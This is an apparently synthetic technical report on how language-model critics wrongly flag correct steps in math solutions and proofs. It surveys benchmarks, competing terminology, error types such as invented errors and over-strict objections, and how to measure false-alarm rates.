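# False alarms by language-model critics on correct reasoning steps

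## How step-by-step critics work and what counts as a false alarm

Language models that solve mathematics problems write out their reasoning in steps, and other language models, called critics, often check those steps. A critic reads a solution, comments on it, and judges the solution or its individual steps correct or incorrect. Many papers call critics "verifiers" or "judges". A critic can accept a wrong step, which is a missed error, or object to a correct step, which is a false alarm. In a false alarm, the critic may report an arithmetic mistake that nobody made, misread an earlier line, or ask for a justification that no competent reader would need.

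### What the critic receives and returns

A step-by-step critic receives a problem and a solution divided into numbered steps. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a collection of 3,400 solutions with expert labels, set a format that later benchmarks adopted. The n steps are numbered from 0 to n − 1, and the critic must return the number of the earliest wrong step, or −1 if it finds no error. The critic is prompted to go through the solution paragraph by paragraph and put the index in a box at the end. It typically comments on each step in free text before giving the index.

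One sample problem asks for a whole number n between 0 and 180 such that cos n° = cos 568°. The critic, an open model called QwQ-32B-Preview, agrees that cosine repeats every 360 degrees and that 568 − 360 = 208. It then tests the claim that cos θ always equals cos(180° − θ) with θ = 30°, gets two values of opposite sign, and returns 2. The alarm is correct because the error is in step 2.

Looking only for the first error avoids having to judge the steps that follow it. If a step computes x = 2 where x should be 3, the later steps may follow every rule of algebra but start from a wrong value, so it is hard to say whether they are correct. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of olympiad-level proofs, counts any step that builds on an error as an error. With this rule, the benchmark can require a yes or no from the critic on every step as well as the index of the first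 mistake.

Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) explain in *Process Reward Models That Think* that a discriminative reward model reads the same kind of input as a critic but returns only a numerical score for each step. Its false alarm is a low score without the stated reason that a critic would give and that a reader could check.

The written comments also contain doubts that don't lead to alarms. Khalifa and colleagues print a critique of a problem about a 4 by 2 by 2 block with a unit cube cut from one corner. At step 2, the critique expresses doubt that the surface area stays the same, then rechecks the geometry and marks the step correct. It expresses doubt again after step 4 but leaves the verdict unchanged, so the critic is counted as raising no alarm. Other outputs contain no verdict. Khalifa and colleagues found that untuned reasoning models sometimes loop, or start solving the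 problem from scratch, until they run out of tokens. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, discard outputs without a boxed answer. A study that counted them as rejections would report more false alarms from the same critic.

This report later discusses three uses of critics. In best-of-n selection, a model writes n solutions to one problem and the critic's ratings determine which one to keep. Lu and colleagues study a similar method, in which the model keeps sampling until the critic accepts a solution. In a revision loop, the solver receives the critic's comments and tries again. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, ran such loops with GPT-4 as both solver and critic. A critic can also direct a human reviewer to the places worth checking. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), an account of economic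 theory research with AI agents, treats each finding as a lead for a person to assess.

### A correct solution and three bad critiques

Take this problem. A theatre has 18 rows of 24 seats. On Friday 150 seats stay empty, and every ticket costs 7 dollars. Can the theatre split the takings equally among three charities, in whole dollars? A solver writes (counting from 1, for ease of reading):

1. The theatre has 18 × 24 = 432 seats.
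2. It sold 432 − 150 = 282 tickets.
3. The takings are 282 × 7 = 1,974 dollars.
4. The digits of 1,974 add up to 21, a multiple of 3, so 3 divides 1,974 and the answer is yes.

Every step is correct. Now suppose that three critics read it.

- **Critic A** objects to step 1: "18 × 24 is 422, not 432, so the seat count is wrong."
- **Critic B** objects to step 3: "Step 2 found 292 tickets, but this step multiplies 282 by 7."
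- **Critic C** objects to step 4: "The solution uses the digit-sum rule without proving it, so the conclusion does not follow."

Critics A and B report hallucinated errors, meaning that the defects they describe are not in the text. The reader can refute A with one multiplication and B by looking at step 2. Critic C's objection is over-strict. The solution does omit a proof of the digit-sum rule, but the solution is still valid because the rule is standard school arithmetic. The reader can't find C's mistake by recalculating and has to judge what a solution at this level may take for granted.

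All three critics would return the index of a step when the correct output is −1. A program that reads only the index cannot distinguish B's misquotation from C's pedantry, or either from the detection of a real error.

### The four outcomes

Compare the critic's verdict on a whole solution with a reference label, usually from human experts, and there are four possibilities.

| | Critic accepts | Critic rejects |
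|---|---|---|
| **Error-free solution** | correct acceptance | false alarm |
| **Flawed solution** | missed error | detection |

The false-alarm rate is the share of error-free solutions that the critic rejects, and the detection rate is the share of flawed solutions that it rejects. For example, if a critic rejects 18 of 120 error-free solutions and 60 of 80 flawed ones, its false-alarm rate is 15 percent and its detection rate is 75 percent.

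A human reviewer who has to read the alarms will care more about alarm precision, the share of all alarms that point to real errors. In this batch it is 60 out of 78, or 77 percent, assuming that the alarm in every rejected flawed solution pointed to the real error. If the same critic checks a better solver, with 180 error-free solutions in 200, it raises 27 false alarms against 15 detections, and its precision falls to 36 percent.

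A critic can reject a flawed solution for a reason unrelated to the flaw, which *When Verification Fails* (2026) calls a "lucky catch". In one of its runs, on graduate-level science questions, the critic rejected 75 flawed solutions but identified the actual error in only 19. Benchmarks in the ProcessBench format partly guard against this by giving credit on a flawed solution only when the critic names the right step, though the stated reason may still be wrong. A critic can therefore have a respectable detection rate even if most of its written objections are false. Anyone who feeds those objections to a solver or a reviewer needs to know whether a paper measured the detection rate or the accuracy of the objections.

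### Alarms on steps and alarms on whole solutions

A false-alarm rate can also be measured per step, as the share of correct steps that the critic flags. This rate tends to be much lower than the rate for whole solutions, because one false alarm is enough to reject a correct solution. Pandit and colleagues count a response as rejected if the critic marks any step wrong, and *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) applies the same rule to proofs. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) uses a graded version of this rule. It estimates the probability that each alleged error is substantial and takes the highest as the solution's rejection score. A single invented error that receives a high probability therefore gives the whole solution a high score, even if the critic's other comments are sensible.

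If a critic flagged each correct step with probability p, independently of the others, it would reject an error-free solution of n steps with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For nine steps and p = 6 percent, this is above 40 percent. In Hard2Verify, where solutions average about nine steps, GPT-5 flagged just under 6 percent of correct steps but rejected only 14 percent of error-free solutions. Its false alarms probably cluster together rather than occurring independently. The step-level rate also includes correct steps in flawed solutions, where a critic may flag a problem a step or two early.

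The false-alarm rate also depends on what the critic is asked. When Pandit and colleagues asked GPT-5 directly for the first wrong step, instead of a yes or no on each step, it rejected 21 percent of the same error-free solutions. "GPT-5's false-alarm rate on Hard2Verify" could therefore mean 6, 14 or 21 percent.

### Correct by whose standard

Whether an alarm is false depends on the label, and labels follow different standards. Zheng and colleagues told their annotators to count as errors miscalculations, invalid deductions, misunderstood concepts, and missing justifications that affect the validity of the solution. *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of university-level proofs, separates fatal errors, which break the argument, from recoverable ones such as slips of notation. Experts annotated each proof in full because the earliest slip is often not the error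 that decides whether the proof is valid. By this standard, a critic that rejects a valid proof over a notation slip has raised a false alarm, even though the slip is real. The same objection might count as a detection under a rule that marks the first error of any size.

Pandit and colleagues grade more strictly and give no credit for a claim that rests on an unjustified one. But they let a solution use a known theorem without proof if the theorem's conditions hold and the solution states and applies it correctly. Critic C would therefore also be wrong under their rules to demand a proof of the digit-sum rule.

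Some false alarms are borderline. In *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) show a ProcessBench step that squares 2.8284 and writes the result as 8. The critic, Qwen3-8B, accepted the result but rejected the step for using an approximation. Taken literally, the objection had some merit, since the square is about 7.9998. But human annotators labeled the solution correct, because 2.8284 plainly stands for √8, so the objection counts as a false alarm. I think most mathematicians would agree with the label, though a numerical analyst might object.

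A right final answer is a poor substitute for expert labels of the individual steps. Among ProcessBench solutions that reached the right answer, experts found a wrong step in 3.5 percent of solutions to grade-school problems and 51.8 percent of solutions to the hardest olympiad problems. A study that treats every solution with a right answer as error-free will therefore count some correct alarms as false.

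### The same outcome under opposite names

Papers on critics use the terms of diagnostic testing, in which a "positive" is whatever the test is meant to detect, but they differ on what a critic is meant to detect. If the positive case is a correct solution, rejecting a valid solution is a "false negative". Kong and colleagues use the term this way, and so do Stechly and colleagues and Lu and colleagues in their work on models that check their own answers. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) does too.

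If the positive case is an error, the names swap, and a false alarm is a false positive. Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, use "false positive" this way for the rejection of a correct proof, as does *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026). Usage varies even within a subfield. *When Verification Fails* also studies self-checking, but it uses the same convention as Naik and colleagues. Zhou and colleagues avoid the problem by calling the two mistakes "over-critical" and "under-critical".

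| Source | Rejecting a valid solution | Accepting a flawed solution | False-alarm rate equals | Detection rate equals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terms used from here on | false alarm | missed error | false-alarm rate | detection rate |
| Kong and colleagues; Stechly and colleagues; Lu and colleagues; *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* | false negative | false positive | false negative rate, or 1 − true positive rate | true negative rate, or 1 − false positive rate |
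| Zhou and colleagues | over-critical mistake | under-critical mistake | 1 − true positive rate | true negative rate (right step required) |
| Naik and colleagues; *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification*; *When Verification Fails* | false positive | false negative | false positive rate | 1 − false negative rate |

In the last row, *When Verification Fails* also counts lucky catches as false positives, so its published count of false positives is larger than the number of correct solutions rejected. The rest of this report uses the term "false-alarm rate", whatever the source calls it.

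The meaning of "precision" flips in the same way. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* uses it for the share of flagged steps that are really wrong (alarm precision), while Lu and colleagues use it for the share of accepted solutions that are really correct. ProcessBench's "F1" score is the harmonic mean of the critic's accuracy on error-free solutions (TPR) and its accuracy on flawed ones (TNR), 2 · TPR · TNR / (TPR + TNR). Pandit and colleagues call this "Balanced F1" to avoid confusion with the textbook F1, which combines precision and recall. A critic that accepts everything or rejects everything scores zero. A middling score can come from accepting too much or rejecting too much, so the two accuracies have to be read separately.

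## Telling invented errors, misreadings and needless demands for rigor apart

Someone has to read the critic's objections one at a time to find out whether a false alarm came from a misquotation, an arithmetic error or an unreasonable demand for rigor.

### Four tests for a single alarm

In most alarms, the critic attributes something to the solution and then draws a conclusion from it. The tests below check these parts in order, starting with the test that takes the least effort.

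1. Find the passage that the alarm refers to, which may be in an earlier step or in the problem statement. If the critic only complains that an argument "lacks rigor", there is nothing to check until it names a place.
2. Check that the passage contains what the critic attributes to it. This exposes misquotations and invented facts.
3. Redo the calculation or inference in dispute. This exposes wrong recalculations and bad logic.
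4. If there is a real defect, decide whether it invalidates the argument. This exposes over-strict objections.

The reader should keep the whole solution open while doing this. As *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* points out, judging steps in isolation can produce spurious failures, because a fact from step 1 looks unsupported to someone who sees only step 6. (The method in that paper also automates the checking of alleged errors.)

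*Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* describes a system in which a critic may mark a step as flawed only if it can point to an exact false statement, an invalid inference from the written premises, a contradiction with a step it has already verified, or a theorem used where it doesn't apply. If the critic can't prove a difficult step for itself, that doesn't count as a flaw.

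Kong and colleagues use a related rule to score critics against expert notes. They count an objection as a match only if it identifies the step the experts marked, gives materially the same reason, and rests on the text of the proof. A reader without expert notes has to redo the step to work out the right reason.

### Misquotations and invented facts

Stechly and colleagues published transcripts in which GPT-4 criticizes its own answers. The model is old, but the transcripts are useful because anyone can check them by hand. One task is to color the vertices of a graph so that no edge joins two vertices of the same color. The printed example has 14 vertices, 17 edges and three colors.

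GPT-4 objected to its second attempt at this graph, claiming that vertices 2 and 3 share an edge and a color, as do 7 and 11, and 9 and 13. Each pair does share a color, but none of the three edges is in the problem. GPT-4 missed a real conflict between vertices 3 and 11, so it was right to reject the coloring, even though every reason it gave was false. Refuting a critic's objections therefore doesn't show that the solution is correct.

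On the third attempt, GPT-4's critique included the objection that vertices 0 and 11 share an edge and both have color 2. This time the edge exists, but the solver had given vertex 0 color 1. The critique also listed two real conflicts, so the reader has to judge each claim separately.

Critics can misread the problem as well as the solution. Khalifa and colleagues show a critique in which QwQ-32B-Preview first copies a function correctly, as (3x − 2)/(x − 2), but later writes that the problem defines it only as "numerator" over "denominator". It then repeats this claim in a loop. The printed output contains no verdict, so the misreading is not a completed false alarm.

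To see how common such inventions were, Stechly and colleagues collected GPT-4's critiques of 500 colorings, including 100 generated to be correct. Of the critiques of those 100, 72 cited an edge that didn't exist, 29 misstated the color of a vertex, and only two did neither. Typically, GPT-4 picked two vertices of the same color and claimed that an edge joined them.

The same habit was less visible on bad colorings. When the researchers colored the vertices at random, 66 of 100 critiques contained no invented edge or color. This is probably because about half of the edges in a random coloring join vertices of the same color, so even a guess will often identify a real conflict. A critic's comments on error-free solutions therefore give a better measure of how often it invents errors.

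### Calculations and inferences that fail when redone

Stechly and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. For example, 4, 9, 9 and 10 can be combined as (9 + 10) − (4 − 9). The researchers gave GPT-4 1,000 expressions that all equaled 24 and asked it to evaluate each one and then say whether it was correct. GPT-4 got 24 for 81.6 percent of them but marked only 79.1 percent as correct.

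Most of these false alarms probably came from wrong arithmetic, which a reader can catch with a calculator. But the two percentages imply that GPT-4 rejected at least 25 expressions that it had evaluated correctly. So it is worth checking whether a critic's verdict matches its own working before redoing any calculations.

Sometimes a critic gets the facts right but applies the rule backwards. In one graph-coloring critique, GPT-4 declared a coloring incorrect because two vertices "are connected but have different colors", which is what the rules require.

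For plans, redoing the work means replaying the actions. In Blocksworld, a standard planning problem, the solver rearranges stacks by moving one block at a time, and each action has preconditions. To pick up a block, for example, the hand must be empty and nothing may sit on top of the block. GPT-4 often got these preconditions wrong. It rejected 22 of 100 plans that a plan-checking program had confirmed as correct. In a version of the problem with obscure names for the actions and objects, it rejected 97 of 100.

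GPT-4's reasons were also poor when its verdict was right. It rejected 70 of 100 Blocksworld plans that contained an impossible action, but identified the action and the unmet precondition in only 8. It rejected all 100 random plans and gave an accurate critique of 2. A solver that follows such comments will often fix the wrong thing, which may be one reason revision didn't help GPT-4 on most of these tasks.

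In more advanced mathematics, a critic can wrongly object to a step because it doesn't recognize two formulations as equivalent. Kong and colleagues call this an interpretation mismatch. In their example, a critic rejected a valid proof about the Borel sets, a family of sets of real numbers built up from intervals, because the proof started from closed intervals rather than open ones.

The proof does use closed intervals, so refuting the critic requires working through the inference, not just rereading the proof. The closed interval [a, b] is the intersection of the open intervals (a − 1/n, b + 1/n), and every open interval is a union of closed ones, so both kinds of interval generate the same family of sets.

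### Real omissions that leave the argument intact

False alarms are hardest to judge when the critic has found something real. Kong and colleagues call it over-strict to reject a valid proof because it omits conventional intermediate steps, uses an equivalent convention at a boundary, or has a presentation flaw that doesn't matter. In their example, a critic rejected a valid stability argument because it used a standard linear approximation without writing out the routine derivation.

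They sorted the verification errors of two models on their benchmark of university-level proofs:

| | GPT-5.5-xhigh | Intern-S2-Preview-35B |
|---|---|---|
| **Valid proofs rejected** | 95 | 17 |
| Over-strict | 94 (98.9%) | 12 (70.6%) |
| Interpretation mismatch | 0 | 5 (29.4%) |
| Other | 1 (1.1%) | 0 |
| **Flawed proofs accepted** | 112 | 251 |
| Missed an unjustified logical leap | 51 (45.5%) | 100 (39.8%) |
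| Missed an incomplete argument | 14 (12.5%) | 45 (17.9%) |
| Missed a computational error | 15 (13.4%) | 32 (12.7%) |
| Missed some other error | 32 (28.6%) | 74 (29.5%) |

GPT-5.5 often treated conventional omissions, equivalent formulations and unimportant choices of notation as substantive errors in proofs where the experts had not marked even a small slip. The benchmark distinguishes fatal errors from recoverable ones, but it counts a proof as correct only if the experts found neither. A critic that objects to a notation slip the experts also listed therefore doesn't add to the 95.

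In the table, GPT-5.5 rejected 94 valid proofs for trivial reasons but also accepted 51 flawed proofs that contained a real unjustified leap. At least part of its trouble is telling which gaps matter, and a general instruction to be more lenient wouldn't fix that.

Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, found similar objections in ProofGrader, their system for scoring competition proofs from 0 to 7. It combines five runs of OpenAI's o3 model, each given a reference solution and a marking scheme. It scored 12.2 percent of solutions more than one point below the experts' scores and 10.8 percent more than one point above. These percentages appear to cover all 435 solutions in the dataset, because they add up to 23 percent, which is also the average of the error rates on the three solver models' work (28.9, 23.3 and 16.9 percent).

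Ma and colleagues then read 50 solutions on which at least two of the five runs had differed from the expert score by two points or more. They describe three causes of low scores, with an example of each but no counts:

- The grader demanded tiny justifications. In a solution to a 2023 USA Mathematical Olympiad problem, the solver used a valid method with coordinates but mislabeled a point. ProofGrader then treated every later claim about angles and collinear points as unproven.
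- It penalized a false start. DeepSeek-R1 began one solution with incorrect equations, then started again and gave a valid argument. The experts graded the final argument, while ProofGrader took off marks for the abandoned one.
- It penalized one flaw twice, first by withholding points for several steps and then by applying a general deduction for a major error.

A reader can test the objection about the mislabeled point by correcting the label and reading on. If the later claims now hold, the objection is only about notation. For the false start, rereading and recalculating won't refute the objection, because the equations that ProofGrader criticized are wrong. The reader has to check whether the final argument uses them, and if it doesn't, the objection fails. The third cause isn't a false alarm, since the flaw is real and only the penalty is too large.

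Critics can also be too lenient, and in one small sample this was the more common mistake. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026) examines 17 cases in which its own checker disagreed with GPT-5.4. The checker was wrong in 13, including 10 where it accepted a solution with an important step missing and 2 where it was too strict. In those two, the solver had used the same pattern of reasoning several times, and the checker required a more explicit statement of the analogy. Seventeen disagreements can't show how often either mistake occurs overall, but they give reason not to dismiss every complaint about a missing step as pedantry.

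### Have stronger models moved from invented errors to excessive rigor?

The results for GPT-4 and GPT-5.5 are weak evidence that models stop inventing errors and start demanding too much rigor as they improve, because the two tasks are so different. A graph coloring has no routine steps to leave out, so a critic that objects to a correct one almost has to invent a defect. A university-level proof leaves something out in nearly every line, which gives a critic many real omissions to object to.

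The two models in the table above read proofs from the same benchmark, so comparing them is fairer. GPT-5.5, the stronger at writing proofs, had a higher share of over-strict rejections and no interpretation mismatches. This fits the idea, but the contrast rests on five rejections by one weaker model. The weaker model doesn't seem to have invented many errors either. Kong and colleagues have no separate category for invented errors, and they put only one of the two models' 112 rejections of valid proofs under "other".

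A model that writes proofs well is not always a strict critic, either. Claude Opus 4.8 was the second-best prover on the undergraduate problems, yet it rejected fewer than 4 percent of valid proofs.

Formal proofs could offer a cleaner test of whether invented errors have become rarer, because each step either follows the rules or doesn't, so an objection can't rest on taste or convention. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026) tested 24 models on writing, checking and completing proofs in a minimal logical notation that a program can check. They report rapid progress since late 2024, with the best models now doing well on several of the basic tasks. But this progress covers more than proof checking, so it doesn't show directly that false alarms have fallen. They also found that many models contradicted their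 own explanations or reversed a verdict partway through an answer.

Even without a stronger model, reasoning before answering can reduce false alarms. When Stechly and colleagues told GPT-4 to reason step by step, its false-alarm rate fell from 20.7 to 4.3 percent on the Game of 24. In graph coloring, the rate fell only from 95.8 to 60.2 percent, so step-by-step reasoning didn't eliminate the invented edges.

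Instructions can also make a critic too strict. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* tests an agent that has to expand every step of a proof and account for every fact it uses. The agent rejected all 10 flawed proofs but failed to verify 3 of the 11 valid ones, because it did not recognize conventions that specialists leave unstated. In at least one of these three cases, an ordinary prompt to judge the whole proof had produced no such objection, so the method was at least partly responsible for the pedantry.

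Ma and colleagues found that the effect of a strict instruction depends on the model. When they told o3 to follow the marking scheme literally, its scores went from almost unbiased to 0.3 points too low on average. Gemini 2.5 Pro had been scoring 0.6 points too high, and the same instruction halved that error.

There is only indirect evidence that invented errors have become rarer. The evidence that over-strict objections have replaced them comes mostly from GPT-5.5 on one benchmark, and the pattern may not hold for other strong models. Someone who uses a recent critic on proofs should be ready to spend time deciding whether omissions matter, but should still reread and recalculate first, since these checks are quick and sometimes settle the question.

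### When a demand for rigor is legitimate

An omission that is harmless in a research paper may be a fault in an exam. Kong and colleagues told their proof-writing models to explain each step, not to skip computations, and to use only well-known theorems, which as a rule of thumb meant theorems with a name and something like a Wikipedia page. Under these instructions, a critic that objects to a skipped computation is more justified than it would be if the proof were in a journal article.

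Written rules don't settle every case. Kong and colleagues told both the experts and the critics to accept a claim only if the proof justified it sufficiently, and to treat plausible but unsupported claims conservatively. The experts still accepted the 94 proofs that GPT-5.5 rejected as insufficiently rigorous. They evidently required less justification for a reader at this level than GPT-5.5 did.

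One proof in the benchmark illustrates a legitimate demand for rigor. The problem is to show that the circle has the shortest perimeter of all smooth closed curves that enclose a given area. The solver shows that a shortest curve would have constant curvature and therefore be a circle, and concludes that the circle is the shortest. The experts marked this conclusion as a fatal error because the solver never showed that a shortest curve exists.

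The argument fails without the missing part, so this objection is more than a request for a formality. The same reasoning would "prove" that 1 is the largest whole number, because any whole number above 1 has a larger square, so no number except 1 could be the largest. The mistake is to assume that there is a largest one. In the proof that drew this objection, the experts also found a mismatch between two sign conventions, but they classed it as recoverable because a small correction repairs it.

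To tell such cases apart, one can try to supply what the critic says is missing. The objection is over-strict if a line or two of standard argument is enough and the grading rules don't require the solver to write it out. The gap is real if filling it requires a new idea.

The attempt may also turn up a counterexample. Ma and colleagues discuss an olympiad solution by DeepSeek-R1 that claims, without proof, that a certain expression is never negative. ProofGrader treated this as a missing justification and gave partial credit. But the expression can be negative, so the claim can't be justified and the method fails. A reader who dismissed the complaint as pedantic would have accepted a false claim, the opposite of an over-strict critic's mistake.

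Critics also need to be given the standard the human graders used. When Ma and colleagues gave o3 a new marking scheme, written by the same model from the same prompt as the original, the average gap between o3's scores and the experts' rose from 0.96 to 1.16 points. Some apparent false alarms may therefore be disagreements about the standard, which are hard to identify when a study doesn't publish its grading rules.

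A false alarm can be partly justified. One of the research-level proofs needs a certain group to be linear, meaning that its elements can be represented as matrices. Specialists assume this by convention, but it doesn't follow from the general definition, and the step-by-step agent did not add the assumption. The experts' label makes this a false alarm, but a mathematician from another field might still reasonably ask for a sentence stating the assumption. A critic can make that request without rejecting the proof.

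## Measuring false alarms on error-free solutions

An evaluator can measure how often a critic raises false alarms by giving it solutions in which experts have found no error and counting how many it rejects. Reading individual alarms shows only what kinds of mistakes the critic makes.

### Building the test

The evaluator also needs flawed solutions, because a critic that accepts everything never raises a false alarm. The flawed and error-free solutions should come from the same solvers and address the same kinds of problem. If the error-free solutions came from textbooks and the flawed ones from a weak model, the critic could sort them by style without checking any mathematics.

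The errors in the flawed solutions can be natural or planted. Pandit and colleagues used only mistakes that models had made unprompted, since planted ones may not resemble them. But planting has the advantage of producing matched pairs. In *EngTrace*, a benchmark of engineering problems, Gull, Safder and colleagues (2026) put one defect into each of 120 clean solutions. Half of the defects were one-digit slips, and the other half misstated a rule or formula without changing any number. The researchers showed model judges the altered step and the original separately, and counted a catch only if the judge flagged the altered step but not the original, so a judge that objects to everything scores zero.

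The number of error-free solutions limits how precisely anyone can estimate the false-alarm rate. If the true rate is 10 percent, the evaluator needs about 140 error-free solutions for a margin of 5 percentage points either way, and about 385 for a margin of 3. Some benchmarks have far fewer. Hard2Verify contains 200 solutions, but its published percentages imply that only 42 are error-free. GPT-5's false-alarm rate of 14 percent therefore represents 6 of those 42 solutions, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 7 to 28 percent. When Pandit and colleagues asked for the first wrong step, the rate rose to 21 percent, a difference of three solutions.

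The same change of prompt had too large an effect on gpt-oss-20B, an open model from OpenAI, to be due to chance. The model rejected 4 of the 42 solutions when it had to judge every step, and 20 when it had to name the first wrong one. Evaluators should therefore measure false alarms with the prompt that the critic will use in practice.

### Who wrote and labeled the solutions

Four benchmarks compare critics with human experts on whole solutions: ProcessBench, Hard2Verify, VerifierBench and QEDBench. VerifierBench is the proof-checking half of AdvancedMathBench, by Kong and colleagues. For QEDBench, Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues (2026) had experts score proofs from 0 to 1.

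| Benchmark | Problems | Solvers | Labelers | What passes as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProcessBench | Grade school to olympiad | 12 open models from the Qwen and Llama families | Experts with doctoral-level training, at least three per solution | No wrong step; a missing justification counts only if it affects validity |
| Hard2Verify | Olympiads and the Putnam competition, mostly 2024 and 2025 | GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 | 52 annotators, 35 with a graduate degree in mathematics or a related field | Every step correct and sufficiently justified |
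| VerifierBench | University exams, doctoral qualifying exams, a student contest, textbooks | Several leading models | Experts with PhD-level training | No fatal error and no recoverable one |
| QEDBench | Advanced undergraduate and early graduate courses | o3-deep-research, GPT-5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.0 Pro, DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | 48 experts, two per problem where possible | A score of at least 0.9, which allows minor gaps in exposition |

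The way a benchmark selects and labels solutions affects the false-alarm rate measured on it. For ProcessBench, Zheng and colleagues first sampled equal numbers of solutions with right and wrong final answers. Three experts then looked for the earliest error in each solution, with a reference solution at hand. If they disagreed, more experts joined until three gave the same result. If no three of five experts agreed, the researchers discarded the solution. They discarded about 30 percent of solutions over the whole process. The remaining 1,179 error-free and 2,221 flawed solutions are ones on which experts can agree, and critics probably raise more disputed alarms on the kind that was discarded.

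To build VerifierBench, Kong and colleagues looked for proofs that are hard to judge. They had a model, Intern-S2-Preview-35B, check each candidate proof several times, then removed the proofs that were trivial to judge and kept plausible ones on which the model's verdicts varied. The resulting 888 proofs are therefore a harder test than a random sample of model-written proofs, and a critic could do better on ordinary proofs.

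Kong and colleagues count a proof with any slip as flawed, so their error-free group is clean, as measuring false alarms requires. But when a critic sensibly accepts a valid proof with a slip of notation, that counts as a missed error, so the critic's detection rate may look worse than under a more lenient standard.

GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote 38 of the 42 error-free solutions in Hard2Verify. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the other 4, out of its 72 solutions. This matters because a critic's false-alarm rate on one solver's work may not carry over to another's. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, flagged 7 percent of the correct steps in its own solutions and 15 percent of those in GPT-5's.

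QEDBench uses two marking schemes. The human experts used one that lets a proof leave out steps that are trivial to a specialist. The model judges used this scheme and also a second one, modeled on undergraduate grading, that requires textbook definitions and step-by-step derivations. A judge that marks a proof down under the second scheme may be correctly applying a stricter standard, so only scores under the first scheme are a fair basis for counting false alarms.

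### Single scores that hide false alarms

Overall accuracy depends on the mix of flawed and error-free solutions. In the part of ProcessBench drawn from Omni-MATH, a collection of olympiad-level problems, 76 percent of solutions are flawed. A critic that rejected every solution there would give the right verdict 76 percent of the time but have a false-alarm rate of 100 percent.

The harmonic mean gives this critic a zero, but it is less helpful for comparing middling critics. The table shows two pairs of critics on another part of ProcessBench, drawn from OlympiadBench. An error counts as detected only if the critic names the right step.

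| Critic | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 35.1% | 30.1% | 46.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 31.0% | 5.9% | 46.7 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 61.4% | 45.4% | 57.8 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 38.7% | 7.4% | 54.6 |

The two Llama models have the same score, but one raises five times as many false alarms as the other. QwQ-32B-Preview scores slightly higher than Qwen2.5-72B but rejects nearly half of all error-free solutions. Plain accuracy is also similar for the second pair, at 59 and 57 percent. Someone who wants to find as many errors as possible might reasonably choose QwQ, and someone whose reviewers have to read every alarm would probably choose Qwen, but neither could base that choice on the single score.

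These rates also depend on how the evaluator runs the critic. The figures in the table come from a majority vote over eight runs. QwQ's false-alarm rate on the same solutions was 68 percent with a single run in which the model always picked its most probable next word.

Researchers still use the harmonic mean as the main score on ProcessBench, for example in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026). Zheng and colleagues also report both accuracies in an appendix, so readers can work out the false-alarm rate, which they couldn't do from the mean alone.

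Pass rates are even less informative, because a judge can pass the right number of proofs while passing the wrong ones. But they sometimes limit what the error rates can be. In QEDBench, the judge Llama 4 Maverick passed 90.2 percent of proofs, while the human experts passed 67.7 percent. If both figures cover the same proofs, the judge passed at least about 70 percent of the proofs the experts failed (22.5 of 32.3 percentage points). It failed only 9.8 percent of all proofs, so even if the experts had passed every one of those, its false-alarm rate would be about 14 percent. For a judge whose pass rate matched the experts', the same calculation would barely narrow the range of either error rate.

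### Rates on easy and hard problems

Zhou and colleagues ran Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on all four parts of ProcessBench with the benchmark's basic prompt.

| Source of the problems | Error-free solutions accepted | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade school) | 96.4% | 54.6% |
| MATH (competitions) | 83.0% | 58.4% |
| OlympiadBench | 76.1% | 54.0% |
| Omni-MATH | 73.4% | 53.8% |

The false-alarm rate rises from 3.6 percent on the grade-school problems of GSM8K to 26.6 percent on Omni-MATH, while the detection rate barely changes. Testing only on easy problems would have greatly understated how often this critic raises false alarms. Solution length doesn't explain most of the increase. Error-free solutions average 5.1 steps in the GSM8K part and 7.4 in the Omni-MATH part, and if the risk of a false alarm at each step were the same in both, the rate on Omni-MATH would be only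 about 5 percent.

A critic can raise far fewer false alarms than this without missing more errors. In Zheng and colleagues' tests, o1-mini, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, rejected 2.1 percent of the error-free GSM8K solutions and 8.3 percent of the Omni-MATH ones. It also found more of the errors than Qwen3-8B did, 88.9 percent on GSM8K and 74.8 percent on Omni-MATH.

Stronger models do not always have low false-alarm rates on advanced mathematics either. GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting ("xhigh") accepted 78.9 percent of the valid proofs in VerifierBench as a whole. Kong and colleagues also looked separately at 91 proofs for 31 problems at doctoral qualifying-exam level. GPT-5.5 accepted only 53.3 percent of the valid proofs in this group, so it raised false alarms on nearly half of them.

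The published percentages suggest a small sample of 46 valid proofs, each of which the critic judged four times. Difficulty alone can't explain the critic's result, because Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 96.5 percent of the same valid proofs and Gemini 3.1 Pro accepted 99.5 percent. Newer models have since overtaken all three, so these figures are better evidence of how much strong critics can differ than of how a current one will behave.

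### From a false-alarm rate to the precision of alarms

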